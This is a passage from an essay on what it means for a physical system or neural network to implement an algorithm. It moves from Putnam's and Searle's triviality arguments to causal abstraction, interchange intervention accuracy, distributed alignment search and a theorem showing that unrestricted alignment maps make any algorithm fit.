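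Requiring separate regions may also be too strict. Chalmers gives the example of virtual memory, where a computer moves a variable's contents from one physical location to another and tracks them with pointers. Neural networks pose a more basic difficulty because variables can share neurons. In the toy network for logical AND, neither x1 nor x2 has its own neuron, but we can change the recovered value of x1 without changing that of x2 by moving the hidden state along the direction (0.94, 0.34). The two values are therefore independent in the sense that matters for an experiment.

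Chalmers allows that a weaker kind of independence might be enough, and directions in the hidden state are a natural choice for the separate parts. It is less clear which other choices to allow. If we also accept curved coordinates, or any reversible re-description of the hidden state, the independence requirement rules out little. A recent theorem about neural networks relies on allowing such re-descriptions.

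### Natural groupings

The most obviously suspicious part of Putnam's proof is the state "s1 or s3". We group these two states of the rock only because we needed both to count as A. According to Shagrir, Godfrey-Smith holds in *Triviality arguments against functionalism* that physical states grouped together must be physically similar, though not necessarily identical. Matthias Scheutz would take the groupings from an established theory, such as circuit theory, which already treats all voltages within a certain range as one state. Copeland rules out labels assigned after the fact. The rock fails this last condition in the fifth minute, when it enters a new state, s5, which our definitions don't classify as A or B until we look up what the automaton does next.

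In 1996 Chalmers doubted that there was any objective line between natural and unnatural states that could limit which computations a system implements. He thought the line would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. By 2012 he tentatively accepted some requirement that the states be natural, but still didn't know how to state it precisely.

The hand-built network shows why this is hard. Its mapping assigns B1 = 0 to both (1, 0) and (0, 1) as states of the first two neurons. These states are about 1.4 apart, but each is only 1 away from (0, 0), to which the mapping assigns B1 = 1. If similarity meant closeness, the condition would reject a good mapping.

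This grouping is reasonable because a short rule describes it, namely that the two activations are unequal, whereas no short rule picks out s1 and s3. Shagrir mentions a formal simplicity constraint that Tyler Millhouse proposed in 2019, and a constraint like it seems more promising than one based on physical similarity. But a rule's simplicity depends on which operations we allow in stating it. Measurement theorists had the same trouble specifying which numerical relations are simple and familiar enough to use.

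### Models as descriptions

Rescorla, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, argues that a computational model is a description, and that a system implements it exactly when the description is accurate. On this view a structure-preserving mapping between model and system is not enough, however natural it is. In his example, an architect orders a lift from an engineer, using a model with four states that combine an open or closed door with the first or second floor. The engineer delivers a box that never moves. It has a door, the right buttons and a red light that turns on or off whenever the model's lift would change floors. The box's states follow one another exactly as the model's do, but the architect fires the engineer because some of the model's states place the lift on the second floor, and the box can't get there.

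Searle's wall can't enter the physical state that the lift model mentions, so it doesn't implement the model. Many models in robotics and engineering also mention particular physical states, and Rescorla's answer is convincing for them.

Rescorla concedes that it doesn't help with models whose states are abstract. Godfrey-Smith's example of a vending machine mixes both kinds. The machine takes 5 or 10 cents, gives out a drink, sometimes with change, and has three inner states. The coins and drinks have to be real, but the inner states seem to be defined only by how they connect the two. For states like these, Rescorla relies on the conditions already described: counterfactuals, separate parts, natural groupings and uniform mechanisms.

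Most claims about trained networks are like the vending machine example, in that the inputs and outputs are particular things, such as pixels or words, while the variables in between are often abstract. We could insist that B1 means "the first pair matches", but then we need to know what gives a state of the network that meaning. Physical structure may not be enough to determine it. Rescorla imagines two physically identical machines, one in a society that writes numbers in base 10 and the other in a society that uses base 13. Given "115" and "20", both produce "15". In base 10, this is the correct remainder when 115 is divided by 20. In base 13, the three numerals stand for 187, 26 and 18, but the remainder when 187 is divided by 26 is 5. So only the first machine implements an algorithm for finding remainders.

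### The comparison with measurement

Matthews and Dresner argue that, because computation parallels numerical measurement, Putnam's and Searle's reasoning would make measurement arbitrary too. Since measurement is plainly not arbitrary, they conclude that something must be wrong with the reasoning.

Suppose the rock cools steadily over the same four minutes, and we define "20 degrees" as "s1 or s3" and "30 degrees" as "s2 or s4". By these definitions, the rock's temperature goes up, down and up again. This mapping from the rock's states to numbers exists, but nobody would conclude from it that there is no fact about how warm the rock is. The mapping fails as a measure of temperature because it doesn't preserve the relation "warmer than", which we can test before assigning any numbers.

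A reductio shows that an argument fails, but not where. The parallel with temperature suggests that the mistake is choosing the grouping to fit the result, instead of first fixing which relations the mapping has to preserve. A sceptic can answer that everyone agrees on the relevant relations for temperature, but those for computation are the point in dispute. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, class Matthews and Dresner with the pragmatists, who hold that scientists' explanatory aims single out the relevant computation. If so, Matthews and Dresner's reply abandons the idea that physical facts alone can single it out.

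Together, the replies seem to defeat the claim that every system implements every computation. Shagrir concludes that Putnam's and Searle's proofs fail once we add Chalmers's conditions, and that anyone who still believes their conclusion needs a new proof. Every object still implements some automaton, such as one with a single state that it never leaves, but this doesn't make a rock computationally equivalent to a laptop.

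### High and low voltages

It doesn't follow that each system implements only one computation. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe an electronic gate whose output is high (1.0 to 1.5 volts) only when both inputs are high, and otherwise low (0.2 to 0.7 volts). The engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example in about 1950. What the gate computes depends on which voltage we call 1:

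| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The third column is AND and the fourth is OR. None of the conditions on implementation favors either reading, because the gate is reliable, its inputs are on separate wires, and both readings group the voltages in the same natural way. The readings differ only in the names they give those groups.

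Two functions are called duals if swapping 0 and 1 throughout turns each into the other. AND and OR are one pair, and XOR and XNOR are another. Some functions are their own duals, so swapping the labels has no effect. NOT is one, because it turns each value into the other whichever labels we use. Fresco and colleagues note that any circuit built only from such functions also avoids the problem. They reject the answer that the gate computes "AND or OR". That answer is true, but it tells us less than either function alone, and a scientist who settled for it when studying a nerve cell would miss whatever the surrounding cells could reveal.

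Papayannopoulos and colleagues distinguish this from a deeper indeterminacy, which comes from how we group physical states. They describe a gate with three voltage ranges. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and in the middle range otherwise. The gate computes XOR if we count the middle range as low, and OR if we count it as high. Both groupings join neighbouring voltages, so requiring natural groupings doesn't favour either. Swapping labels can't turn XOR into OR, so these are different structures in the same device, much as two sets of height thresholds gave different categories for the same people.

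Labels also matter for numbers other than 0 and 1. A device that adds can serve as a multiplier if we relabel each number x as 2 to the power x, so that 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 × 8 = 32. People multiplied with slide rules this way for centuries. We can likewise represent laying rods end to end by multiplication instead of addition.

Philosophers disagree about what settles the choice, and about whether anything has to. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, describe these as cases where there is no fact of the matter about which function the system is computing. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, argues that what the voltages represent can determine the function. He imagines a gate whose output is high when at least one input is high, connected to pressure sensors on a robot's gripper. If high voltage stands for contact, a high output indicates contact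 on the left or the right, and OR explains what the arm does. If low voltage stands for contact, a low output indicates contact on both sides, and AND explains it. Frances Egan replies, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, that the relevant facts outside the gate are ordinary causal facts about how voltages affect the arm's behaviour, and that facts about representation add nothing to the explanation. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, appeal instead to the system's function in its wider environment.

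This dispute matters less for a trained network's inputs and outputs, because the training task already specifies which input stands for which object or word and which output counts as "true". Everyone who studies the network uses the same conventions for these, but no such convention covers the variables in between.

### Two "same" detectors or two "different" detectors

In the gate circuit for hierarchical equality, B1 and B2 are 1 when their pairs match, and C = XNOR(B1, B2) is the answer. Suppose we keep the labels of the inputs and the answer but swap 0 and 1 for one or both of the middle variables. The gates then have to change as follows:

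| Labels swapped | Gate for B1 | Gate for B2 | Gate for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | XNOR | XNOR | XNOR |
| B1 only | XOR | XNOR | XOR |
| B2 only | XNOR | XOR | XOR |
| B1 and B2 | XOR | XOR | XNOR |

All four circuits give the right answer on all sixteen inputs. Swapping both labels turns two "same" detectors into two "different" detectors and leaves the last gate unchanged. The circuits also agree with the network under every intervention. Making the first two neurons equal counts as setting B1 to 1 under one description and to 0 under another, but it is the same change to the network, so no experiment on the network can favour one row of the table over the others.

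One answer is that these are four different algorithms, because an algorithm in this setting is a causal model and the four models contain different functions. XNOR and XOR, for example, disagree on every input. By the standard that Fresco and colleagues apply to the AND/OR gate, it would then be indeterminate which algorithm the network implements. One possible reason to prefer one label relies on the custom of writing activity as 1 and silence as 0, but nothing in the gate circuit depends on that custom. In the hand-built network, for example, "different" may seem the more natural meaning for a 1, because the first two neurons are both silent when the pair matches and one of them is active when it doesn't.

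The other answer is that there is one algorithm with four notations. On this view, swapping a label is an admissible transformation, like changing metres to feet, as long as the swap includes the matching change of gates. André Curtis-Trudel takes a related view in "The Determinacy of Computation", arguing that a system has a unique computational identity once we fix a labelling scheme. Shagrir cites a forthcoming paper by Colin Klein whose title expresses the point as "Isomorphism, Not Indeterminacy".

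For claims about how a network solves a task, the second answer is better. The four descriptions make the same predictions, and in all of them the network compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results. This is enough to exclude the lookup table and the circuit that compares A1 with A3. But we can no longer make claims that depend on the label. A researcher who finds B1 in a network cannot conclude that the network has a concept of sameness rather than one of difference, which would matter to a psychologist comparing the network with a chimpanzee.

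This answer works only if we restrict which transformations are allowed. Swapping labels one variable at a time never changes which variables depend on which. Suppose we also allowed transformations that mix variables, and replaced B1 and B2 with E1 = B1 and E2 = XNOR(B1, B2). This is reversible, since we can recover B2 from E1 and E2. But in the new description, E2 gives the answer to the whole task in a single step, the final gate only copies it, and no variable represents the comparison within the second pair.

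## Causal abstraction as a test of implementation

The circuit with E1 and E2 is only a re-description of the gate circuit, but many people would hesitate to call them the same algorithm. Causal abstraction is a theory in which we must state which re-descriptions we allow. It began as a way to decide when a coarse causal model, such as one of the weather, is consistent with a much more detailed one. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose it as an analysis of what it means to implement an algorithm, and researchers also use it to test claims about real networks.

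### Matching interventions

Call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level. Both are causal models, and Run(L) stands for the values that all of L's variables take when we run it. An intervention i turns L into a slightly different model, L_i, which we can run as well. H is an exact transformation of L if there are two mappings, τ from states of L to states of H and ω from interventions on L to interventions on H, such that

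τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the resulting state. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm under it. Both routes must lead to the same state of the algorithm. The mappings don't have to cover everything that could happen in the network, but every state of the algorithm, and every intervention on it that we want to consider, needs at least one counterpart.

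This mapping is a homomorphism, like the one that assigns lengths to rods, but it must preserve the effects of interventions as well as what happens in ordinary runs. This condition therefore includes Chalmers's requirement that a system's transitions hold counterfactually.

How strict the test is depends on which interventions we consider. Suppose we consider only those that set the inputs, and let τ compute B1, B2 and C from the network's four input neurons alone, using the gates' own rules. (We can pair algorithm states that no input produces with network states that no input produces.) The equation then holds for any network with four inputs, even one that outputs nonsense, because the match comes entirely from the mapping, as with Putnam's rock.

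### A place for each variable

An exact transformation guarantees that the two models agree under interventions, but *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that it doesn't locate the algorithm's variables in the network. Constructive abstraction locates them with an alignment, which assigns each variable X its own group of network variables, Π_X, and a function π_X that maps the group's values to a value of X.

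The alignment determines both mappings, τ and ω. τ translates a state of the network by applying each π_X to its own group of neurons. ω translates an intervention that overwrites the whole group Π_X with values z into one that sets X to π_X(z). H is a constructive abstraction of L if the equation above holds for these mappings. The trick with the inputs now fails, because the input neurons already belong to A1, A2, A3 and A4, and B1 needs its own neurons that affect the output.

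*Causal Abstraction* breaks every such alignment down into three operations, which turn the hand-built network for hierarchical equality into the gate circuit:

1. Drop the variables that have no counterpart. Here these are the four neurons of layer two, so the output now depends directly on layer one.
2. Merge each group into a single variable. The first two neurons become one variable with the possible values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and so do the other two.
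3. Merge values that the algorithm doesn't distinguish. Here (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "differs".

### The hand-built network in full

The network multiplies its list of inputs by the matrix W1 and applies ReLU, then does the same with W2 and W3:

```
W1 =  1 -1  0  0      W2 =  1 -1  1  0      W3 =  1
     -1  1  0  0            1 -1  1  0            1
      0  0  1 -1           -1  1  0  1           -0.99
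      0  0 -1  1           -1  1  0  1           -0.99
```

The last two weights have to be negative. Geiger, Harding and Icard give them as +0.99, but then the network would output 1.98, meaning "false", when both pairs differ and the correct answer is "true". *Causal Abstraction* subtracts both terms in its formula for a larger version of the network.

An interchange intervention takes two inputs, a base and a source. We run the network on the source and record the activations of one group. Then we run it on the base, overwrite that group with the recorded activations, and let the computation continue. In the algorithm, we do the same with the corresponding variable. Here the base is (1, 1, 1, 0), the source is (0, 0, 0, 0), and we replace the third and fourth neurons of layer one, which correspond to B2:

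| | Base (1, 1, 1, 0) | Base with B2 from (0, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer one | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Layer two | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Output neuron | 0.01 | 0 |
| Output translated to C | 0 | 1 |
| B1 and B2 in the gate circuit | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| C in the gate circuit | 0 | 1 |

The last row matches the translated output in both columns. The intervention makes the network treat the second pair as a match, although the inputs still differ, and the network's answer changes as the circuit predicts.

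The network and the circuit can disagree if we overwrite neurons with values that no input produces. Suppose both pairs match and we set the first two neurons to 1 each. The two activations are equal, so by the rule for B1 the first pair still counts as a match, and the circuit predicts "true". But the network adds the activations to get a difference of 2, then outputs 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "false". The function for B1 must therefore be undefined for (1, 1).

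*Causal Abstraction* allows such gaps, whereas Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, who introduced constructive abstraction in 2019, required the functions to cover every value. Allowing gaps is reasonable if we want to know how the network solves its task, but even a perfect result then gives us no information about activations the network doesn't produce by itself.

### Changing the coordinates

Constructive abstraction requires separate neurons for separate variables, and the toy network for logical AND fails this requirement. Suppose we assign h1 to the variable that copies x1, and h2 to the variable that copies x2. The hidden state is (−0.34, 0.94) on the base input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) on the source input (1, 1). If we set the algorithm's copy of x1 to its source value, both variables are 1 and the algorithm outputs "true". If we set h1 to its source value, the hidden state becomes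 (0.60, 0.94) and the network outputs 1.54 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false".

We can fix this by rotating the hidden state by 20 degrees before the swap. The new coordinates are 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2, which equals x1, and −0.34·h1 + 0.94·h2, which equals x2. In these coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives the hidden state (0.60, 1.28). The output is 0.08, which means "true", as the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues, who devised the example, call this a distributed interchange intervention, because the swapped value is spread over several neurons.

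The rotation is an example of an alignment map, an invertible function φ that describes the same network L with different variables. Because φ is invertible, no information is lost, and *Causal Abstraction* proves that the re-described network φ(L) is always an exact transformation of L.

Geiger, Harding and Icard combine the two ideas in what they call abstraction under translation. Let C be a class of alignment maps, such as all rotations. A network L implements an algorithm H, relative to C, if C contains some map φ for which H is a constructive abstraction of φ(L). So we may change the network's coordinates with a map from C before grouping them into variables. This definition requires only separate coordinates for separate parts of a computation, whereas Chalmers required separate regions of the physical system.

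Whether a system implements an algorithm can depend on C, as the circuit with E1 and E2 shows. Geiger, Harding and Icard use the same circuit under other names. E1 is the same as B1, and E2 is already the final answer. If C contains only the map that changes nothing, this circuit doesn't implement the gate circuit, because B1 and B2 would both need E1 in their groups, and groups may not overlap. If C also contains the map that replaces E2 with XNOR(E1, E2), applying that map gives the gate circuit itself, so the circuit with E1 and E2 implements it.

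The interventions that support the second verdict are strange. To set B1 to 0 in the circuit with E1 and E2, we have to fix E1 at 0 and also replace the gate for E2 with XOR(A3, A4), which ignores the first pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask whether we would want to say that such a circuit implements the gate circuit. They still accept this as implementation in a minimal sense, because we can control the circuit exactly as the algorithm describes, but they doubt that it explains much.

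A rotation also changes several neurons at once, so we can't reject alignment maps just because they make interventions less direct. Any limit on the maps has to come from the choice of C. The definition requires only that some map in C works. It doesn't specify how many others would work, or whether they would lead to different algorithms.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

To test an attribution in practice, researchers run many interchange interventions and count how often the network does what the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is

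IIA = (interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output) ÷ (interventions tried)

If the base and the source are always the same input, the intervention changes nothing, and IIA equals the network's accuracy at matching the algorithm's outputs.

The researcher doesn't need to know beforehand which activations correspond to which values. If the algorithm has B1 = 1 on some input, then the activations that this input produces in B1's group count as "B1 = 1". This fails if two inputs produce the same activations but the algorithm gives them different values, which is why the first layer of the hand-built network can't carry the identity of the first object.

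With sixteen possible bases and sixteen possible sources, the hand-built network allows 256 interventions on B1, 256 on B2, and another 4,096 that replace both variables, each from its own source. The network's output matches the gate circuit's in every case, so its IIA is 100 per cent.

A bad alignment can also get a fairly high score. If we assign no neurons to B1, an intervention on B1 changes nothing in the network. The network's output is still right whenever the base and the source have the same value of B1, which is half the time, so this alignment scores 50 per cent. If we assign only the first neuron to B1, the score rises to 11 out of 16, or 69 per cent, which is a poor result on a task where finding nothing scores 50.

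IIA is also less strict than constructive abstraction because it compares only outputs, whereas constructive abstraction requires every variable in the algorithm to match.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a related method from 2022, makes every replacement of activations that a hypothesis implies shouldn't change the network's behaviour, then measures how much of the network's performance remains. In the hierarchical equality task, for example, the activations for the first pair should be interchangeable between any two inputs with the same value of B1. Redwood Research used the method to study how a small language model continues repeated text and how another model checks whether parentheses balance. But *Causal Abstraction* notes that causal scrubbing never intervenes on the algorithm. It tests whether differences that shouldn't matter affect the network's behaviour, while an interchange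 intervention can also test whether changing B1 has the effect the algorithm predicts.

### Searching for a rotation

In the toy network, we could work out the right rotation from the weights. This is much harder in a trained network, and we can't try every possible rotation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore introduced distributed alignment search, which finds the rotation by training.

The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many rotated coordinates to assign to each of the algorithm's variables. The method then performs many distributed interchange interventions. After each batch, it compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions and adjusts the rotation slightly to bring the two closer. The network's weights stay fixed, so adjusting the rotation changes only how we describe the network.

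They applied it to their three-layer network for hierarchical equality. These are the best scores at the first layer for three algorithms that all solve the task:

| Intermediate variables | Learned rotation | Best groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The gate circuit fitted perfectly with a rotation but scored at most 0.73 without one, where finding nothing would score about 0.50. The rotation helps because each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so it can use a combination of neurons as easily as a single neuron. Nothing in training therefore requires each variable to stay in its own neurons, and in practice training tends to spread variables over large, overlapping sets of neurons.

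The scores are the best of three searches, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues measured them on the same interventions they used for training. The scores therefore show how well some rotation can fit those interventions, but not how well it would predict new ones. The low scores in the last row are still informative, because the same kind of search could not make that algorithm fit.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran the search on networks with random weights, which performed the task no better than chance. If the search had found the algorithm there, a high score would be weak evidence that a network implements it. The search couldn't raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. They take the experiment as a check that the method can't create new behaviour from random structure. That seems right for networks of ordinary size,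 but the result for very wide layers suggests that the search can find a match that training didn't produce if the layer is wide enough.

Another experiment shows how a perfect score can mislead us about what a variable means. It used BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car". Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "not playing sitars" doesn't entail "not playing instruments". A simple algorithm for the task has one variable for whether the first of the differing words entails the second and another for whether the sentences are negated. At the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, this algorithm reached an IIA of 100 per cent.

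Geiger, Wu and colleagues then searched inside the part of the hidden state that they had matched to "entails" and found that it split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. BERT seemed to be storing "taxi" and "car" instead of the relation between them. The score was still perfect because replacing both words also replaces the relation. They ran the same check on the network for hierarchical equality and found that the variable for "the first pair matches" did not contain the identity of the first object. This is much better evidence that the network represents the relation itself.

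Researchers now use the method on much larger models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to study how the language model Llama adds with concepts that repeat in a cycle. To keep the search manageable, the study learns only the few perpendicular directions that a variable needs, not a rotation of the whole hidden state.

Rotations may not be enough for every network. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as the size of the vector. When a symbol appears twice, both copies lie along the same line and no rotation can separate them, which is a reason to consider a wider class of maps. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can produce variables that look perfect but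 that the network doesn't use.

### Coarser and finer algorithms

Two algorithms in the table above reached 0.99 or more on the same network, which is possible because one is a coarser version of the other. If we drop B2 from the gate circuit, the final step has to compare the second pair itself, and the result is the algorithm that works out only whether the first pair matches. Any network that implements the gate circuit therefore also implements this coarser algorithm.

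If we drop B1 as well, only the inputs and the answer remain. The algorithm then specifies only which answer goes with which input, so every network that solves the task implements it. In that sense, even the hand-built network implements a lookup table. To test the table as a competing algorithm, we have to give it an intermediate step, such as finding the right row among sixteen before fetching the answer. The variable for the row needs sixteen values, but the hand-built network's hidden layers have only nine different states between them, so the network does not implement this table.

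A network always implements itself. Sun and Toneva similarly point out that every circuit is a valid, though not useful, interpretation of itself. So a network always implements more than one algorithm, ranging from a bare list of inputs and answers to the full computation its weights define. Two algorithms that fit the same network pose a problem only when neither is a coarser version of the other, because a coarser and a finer description can both be true.

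### Algorithms that nearly fit

Large networks rarely match a simple algorithm perfectly, so *Causal Abstraction* also defines approximate abstraction. It replaces the demand that the two sides of the equation be equal with a score:

score = S[ Sim( τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i)) ) ], with i drawn from P

Sim measures how similar or different the two states are, P determines how often we try each intervention, and S summarises the results in one number. IIA is the case where Sim is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't, and S is the average.

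The choice between average and largest error can matter a great deal. Suppose we describe addition by an algorithm that rounds both numbers down to the nearest ten before adding them. For 17 + 25, it gives 10 + 20 = 30, but the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The algorithm is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The average error is therefore 4.5, while the largest is 10. In 2019, Beckers and colleagues proposed using the largest error. IIA uses an average, so a score of 97 per cent could mean that failures are scattered across many kinds of input, or that the algorithm always fails on one important kind. *Causal Abstraction* suggests that, for safety purposes, we might demand a perfect fit on some inputs and accept a looser fit on others.

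If we accept near fits, more than one algorithm can fit a network, and no score can settle which one the network implements. Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality for a hundred kinds of object, except that when the second pair is a pentagon followed by a hexagon, it treats them as the same and gives the wrong answer. The gate circuit describes this network correctly for all but one of the 10,000 possible second pairs. Another algorithm describes it perfectly. It is the same as the gate circuit, except that B2 is 1 if the objects in the second pair match or if they are a pentagon followed by a hexagon.

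Geiger, Harding and Icard answer that, strictly speaking, the network implements the complicated algorithm. But most people would say that it compares the objects and makes a mistake about pentagons and hexagons. We can call this a mistake only if we describe the network by the simpler algorithm, because according to the complicated one, the network did what it was supposed to do. Many philosophical accounts hold that something can represent a property only if it can also misrepresent it. If they are right, requiring an exact fit would make it hard to say that networks represent anything.

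Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a few reasons to prefer the simpler algorithm. A larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, which would make the gate circuit a kind of standard for the network. Simpler algorithms may also give better predictions of what a network will do on new inputs.

However, when an algorithm nearly fits a network, a different one may fit better. If we delete the second neuron from the hand-built network, it can no longer detect that the first pair differs when the inputs are 0 and 1 in that order, and the gate circuit's IIA drops to 75 per cent. An equally short rule describes the damaged network perfectly: B1 is 1 unless A1 is 1 and A2 is 0. This is clearly a better description than saying that the network compares the first pair but often makes mistakes, because it is exact and just as simple. With the pentagon and the hexagon,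 we would have to add a special exception to gain one case in 10,000. Between these extremes, approximate abstraction gives no rule for how much accuracy to give up for a simpler algorithm.

We can also improve a near fit by keeping the simple algorithm and choosing a more complicated alignment map. This can't correct wrong answers, because the meaning of the outputs is fixed in advance, but it can turn failed interventions into successful ones. In the trained network for hierarchical equality, adding a rotation to the map raised the gate circuit's score from 0.73 to 1.00, although neither the network nor the algorithm had changed. A rotation is a modest addition, but if we put no limit on the map, then, under mild conditions, any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

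## What follows if any alignment map is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The theorem applies to the tests researchers run in practice, where every swapped-in value comes from running the network on some input. The alignment map may apply any invertible function to each hidden layer, but it may not mix layers or change the inputs and outputs. If the network meets five conditions, some such map gives an IIA of 100 per cent for every algorithm that solves the task. For hierarchical equality, the gate circuit would pass, and so would the algorithm that carries the first object's identity forward and a lookup table that first finds the right row.

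### The five assumptions

The theorem assumes that:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
2. No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some hidden state makes the network give that answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in layers that follow the order of the algorithm's steps, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
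5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The possible texts and digital images are countable, because a text is a finite string of tokens and an image is a finite grid of pixels with finitely many colours.

The second assumption is more demanding. A ReLU layer can easily give two inputs the same hidden state. The hand-built network for hierarchical equality does this with (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Transformers are more likely to meet the assumption. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives every input its own hidden state, because two inputs could share one only if some weight took one exact value. Their proof covers networks before training and ignores rounding. They also compared the hidden states of 1,280,000 random inputs in the small trained network from their experiments and found no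 two alike.

A language model with a very large vocabulary may be unable to make some tokens its top choice, because its last layer may be too narrow. This seems to be rare in practice. Modern networks are also far larger than the algorithms people test, so they seldom lack room for the algorithm. Finally, the network has to solve the task, because replacing an input's activations with themselves changes nothing, and any wrong answer is therefore already a mismatch with the algorithm. Real networks usually meet this last condition only approximately.

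### How the proof works

Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality for inputs of four objects, each 0 or 1, and one of its layers has two neurons and a different hidden state for each of the sixteen inputs. We number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading them as binary numbers, so (0, 0, 1, 1) is 3 and (1, 1, 0, 0) is 12. We then choose an alignment map that turns the hidden state for input n into the coordinates (n, n), so each coordinate alone identifies the input. We assign the first coordinate to the algorithm's intermediate variable and leave the second unassigned.

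Let the base be input 3 and the source input 12. The interchange intervention replaces the base's first coordinate with the source's, which gives (12, 3). No input produces this pair, so we are still free to choose which hidden state it stands for, and we make the choice by asking what the algorithm predicts:

- If the variable is the identity of the first object, the source sets it to 1. The algorithm compares this with the base's second object, 0, and finds a difference. The second pair matches, so the answer is "false". We let (12, 3) stand for a hidden state from which the network outputs "false".
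- If the variable is B1, "the first pair matches", the source sets it to 1. The second pair matches too, so the answer is "true". We let (12, 3) stand for a hidden state from which the network outputs "true".

There are 256 such pairs of coordinates. The network itself produces 16 of them. For each of the other 240, we look up the algorithm's answer and pick a hidden state from which the network outputs that answer. The map is invertible as long as we never pick the same hidden state twice.

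When the list of inputs is endless, we need to be sure that we never run out of hidden states. Countably many inputs use up only countably many of them. But if one hidden state leads to a certain answer, so do all the states close enough to it, because a tiny change in the hidden state changes the network's output scores only slightly. Each answer therefore has uncountably many hidden states to choose from. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer, while making sure that each layer keeps a record of what happened in the earlier ones. (A computer stores activations with limited precision, so strictly speaking the proof is about idealised networks.)

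Sutter and colleagues call the result "a form of extreme overfitting". In the small example, 240 of the 256 correct predictions come from using the algorithm to build the map. The network contributes only a distinct hidden state for each input and some way of producing each answer.

### Why the usual replies to Putnam don't help

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the theorem as "an even stronger triviality argument" than Putnam's or Searle's. Putnam's mapping fitted only a single run of the rock, whereas the theorem's alignment map covers every input and every interchange intervention, so all the relevant counterfactuals are true.

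Chalmers's requirement of separate parts ruled out input memories, because replacing one part's memory didn't have the right effect on the others. In the theorem, such a replacement does have the right effect, because we chose the hidden state for each mixture of records to ensure this. Chalmers's stricter requirement, that each part occupy its own region of the system, would still rule out the map, because each new coordinate depends on all the neurons in the layer. But it would also rule out rotations, and therefore most of what researchers have found using distributed alignment search.

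So Putnam's weaker claim, that the right inputs and outputs are enough to implement an automaton, is true of many neural networks if we accept every alignment map.

### Experiments with three kinds of map

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps, beginning with hierarchical equality. Their network had three layers of 16 neurons, each object was a list of four numbers, and the network answered more than 99 per cent of questions correctly. They compared three kinds of map:

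- The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, so the search only chooses which neurons to group.
- An orthogonal map rotates the hidden state, and may also reflect it. Distributed alignment search normally uses this kind.
- A reversible network is a neural network in which every step has an exact inverse. It can bend and fold the space of hidden states, and adding layers makes it more flexible. The main experiments used ten.

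They fitted the maps on 1,280,000 interventions and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones. The identity map generally did worst. With rotations, the gate circuit's score fell sharply at the third layer, which a researcher would normally take as evidence of where in the network the comparisons happen. With the reversible network, the drop disappeared, and the gate circuit scored close to 100 per cent at every layer, as did the coarser algorithm that compares only the first pair.

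The algorithm that carries the first object's identity forward stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues found that the reversible network never got above 55 per cent, even on the interventions used to fit it. When it had only 1,000 interventions to fit, it reached more than 99 per cent on those. This suggests that it could memorise a small set of interventions but lacked the capacity for a large one.

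Training also makes the job harder. Among the raw inputs, the closest two with the same results on both comparisons are about half as far apart as the closest two that differ on at least one. By the third layer, the closest matching pair is about 45 times closer together than the closest differing pair. Training has squeezed matching inputs together, so the hidden states still encode the first object's identity, but only in minute differences.

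### Two rival algorithms with a known answer

Usually nobody knows which algorithm a trained network uses, so a high score for a surprising algorithm might be a discovery. Sutter and colleagues removed this doubt with another task, which has three pairs of objects. Let p, q and r mean that the first, second and third pairs match, respectively. The answer is "true" if q is true and at least one of p and r is true.

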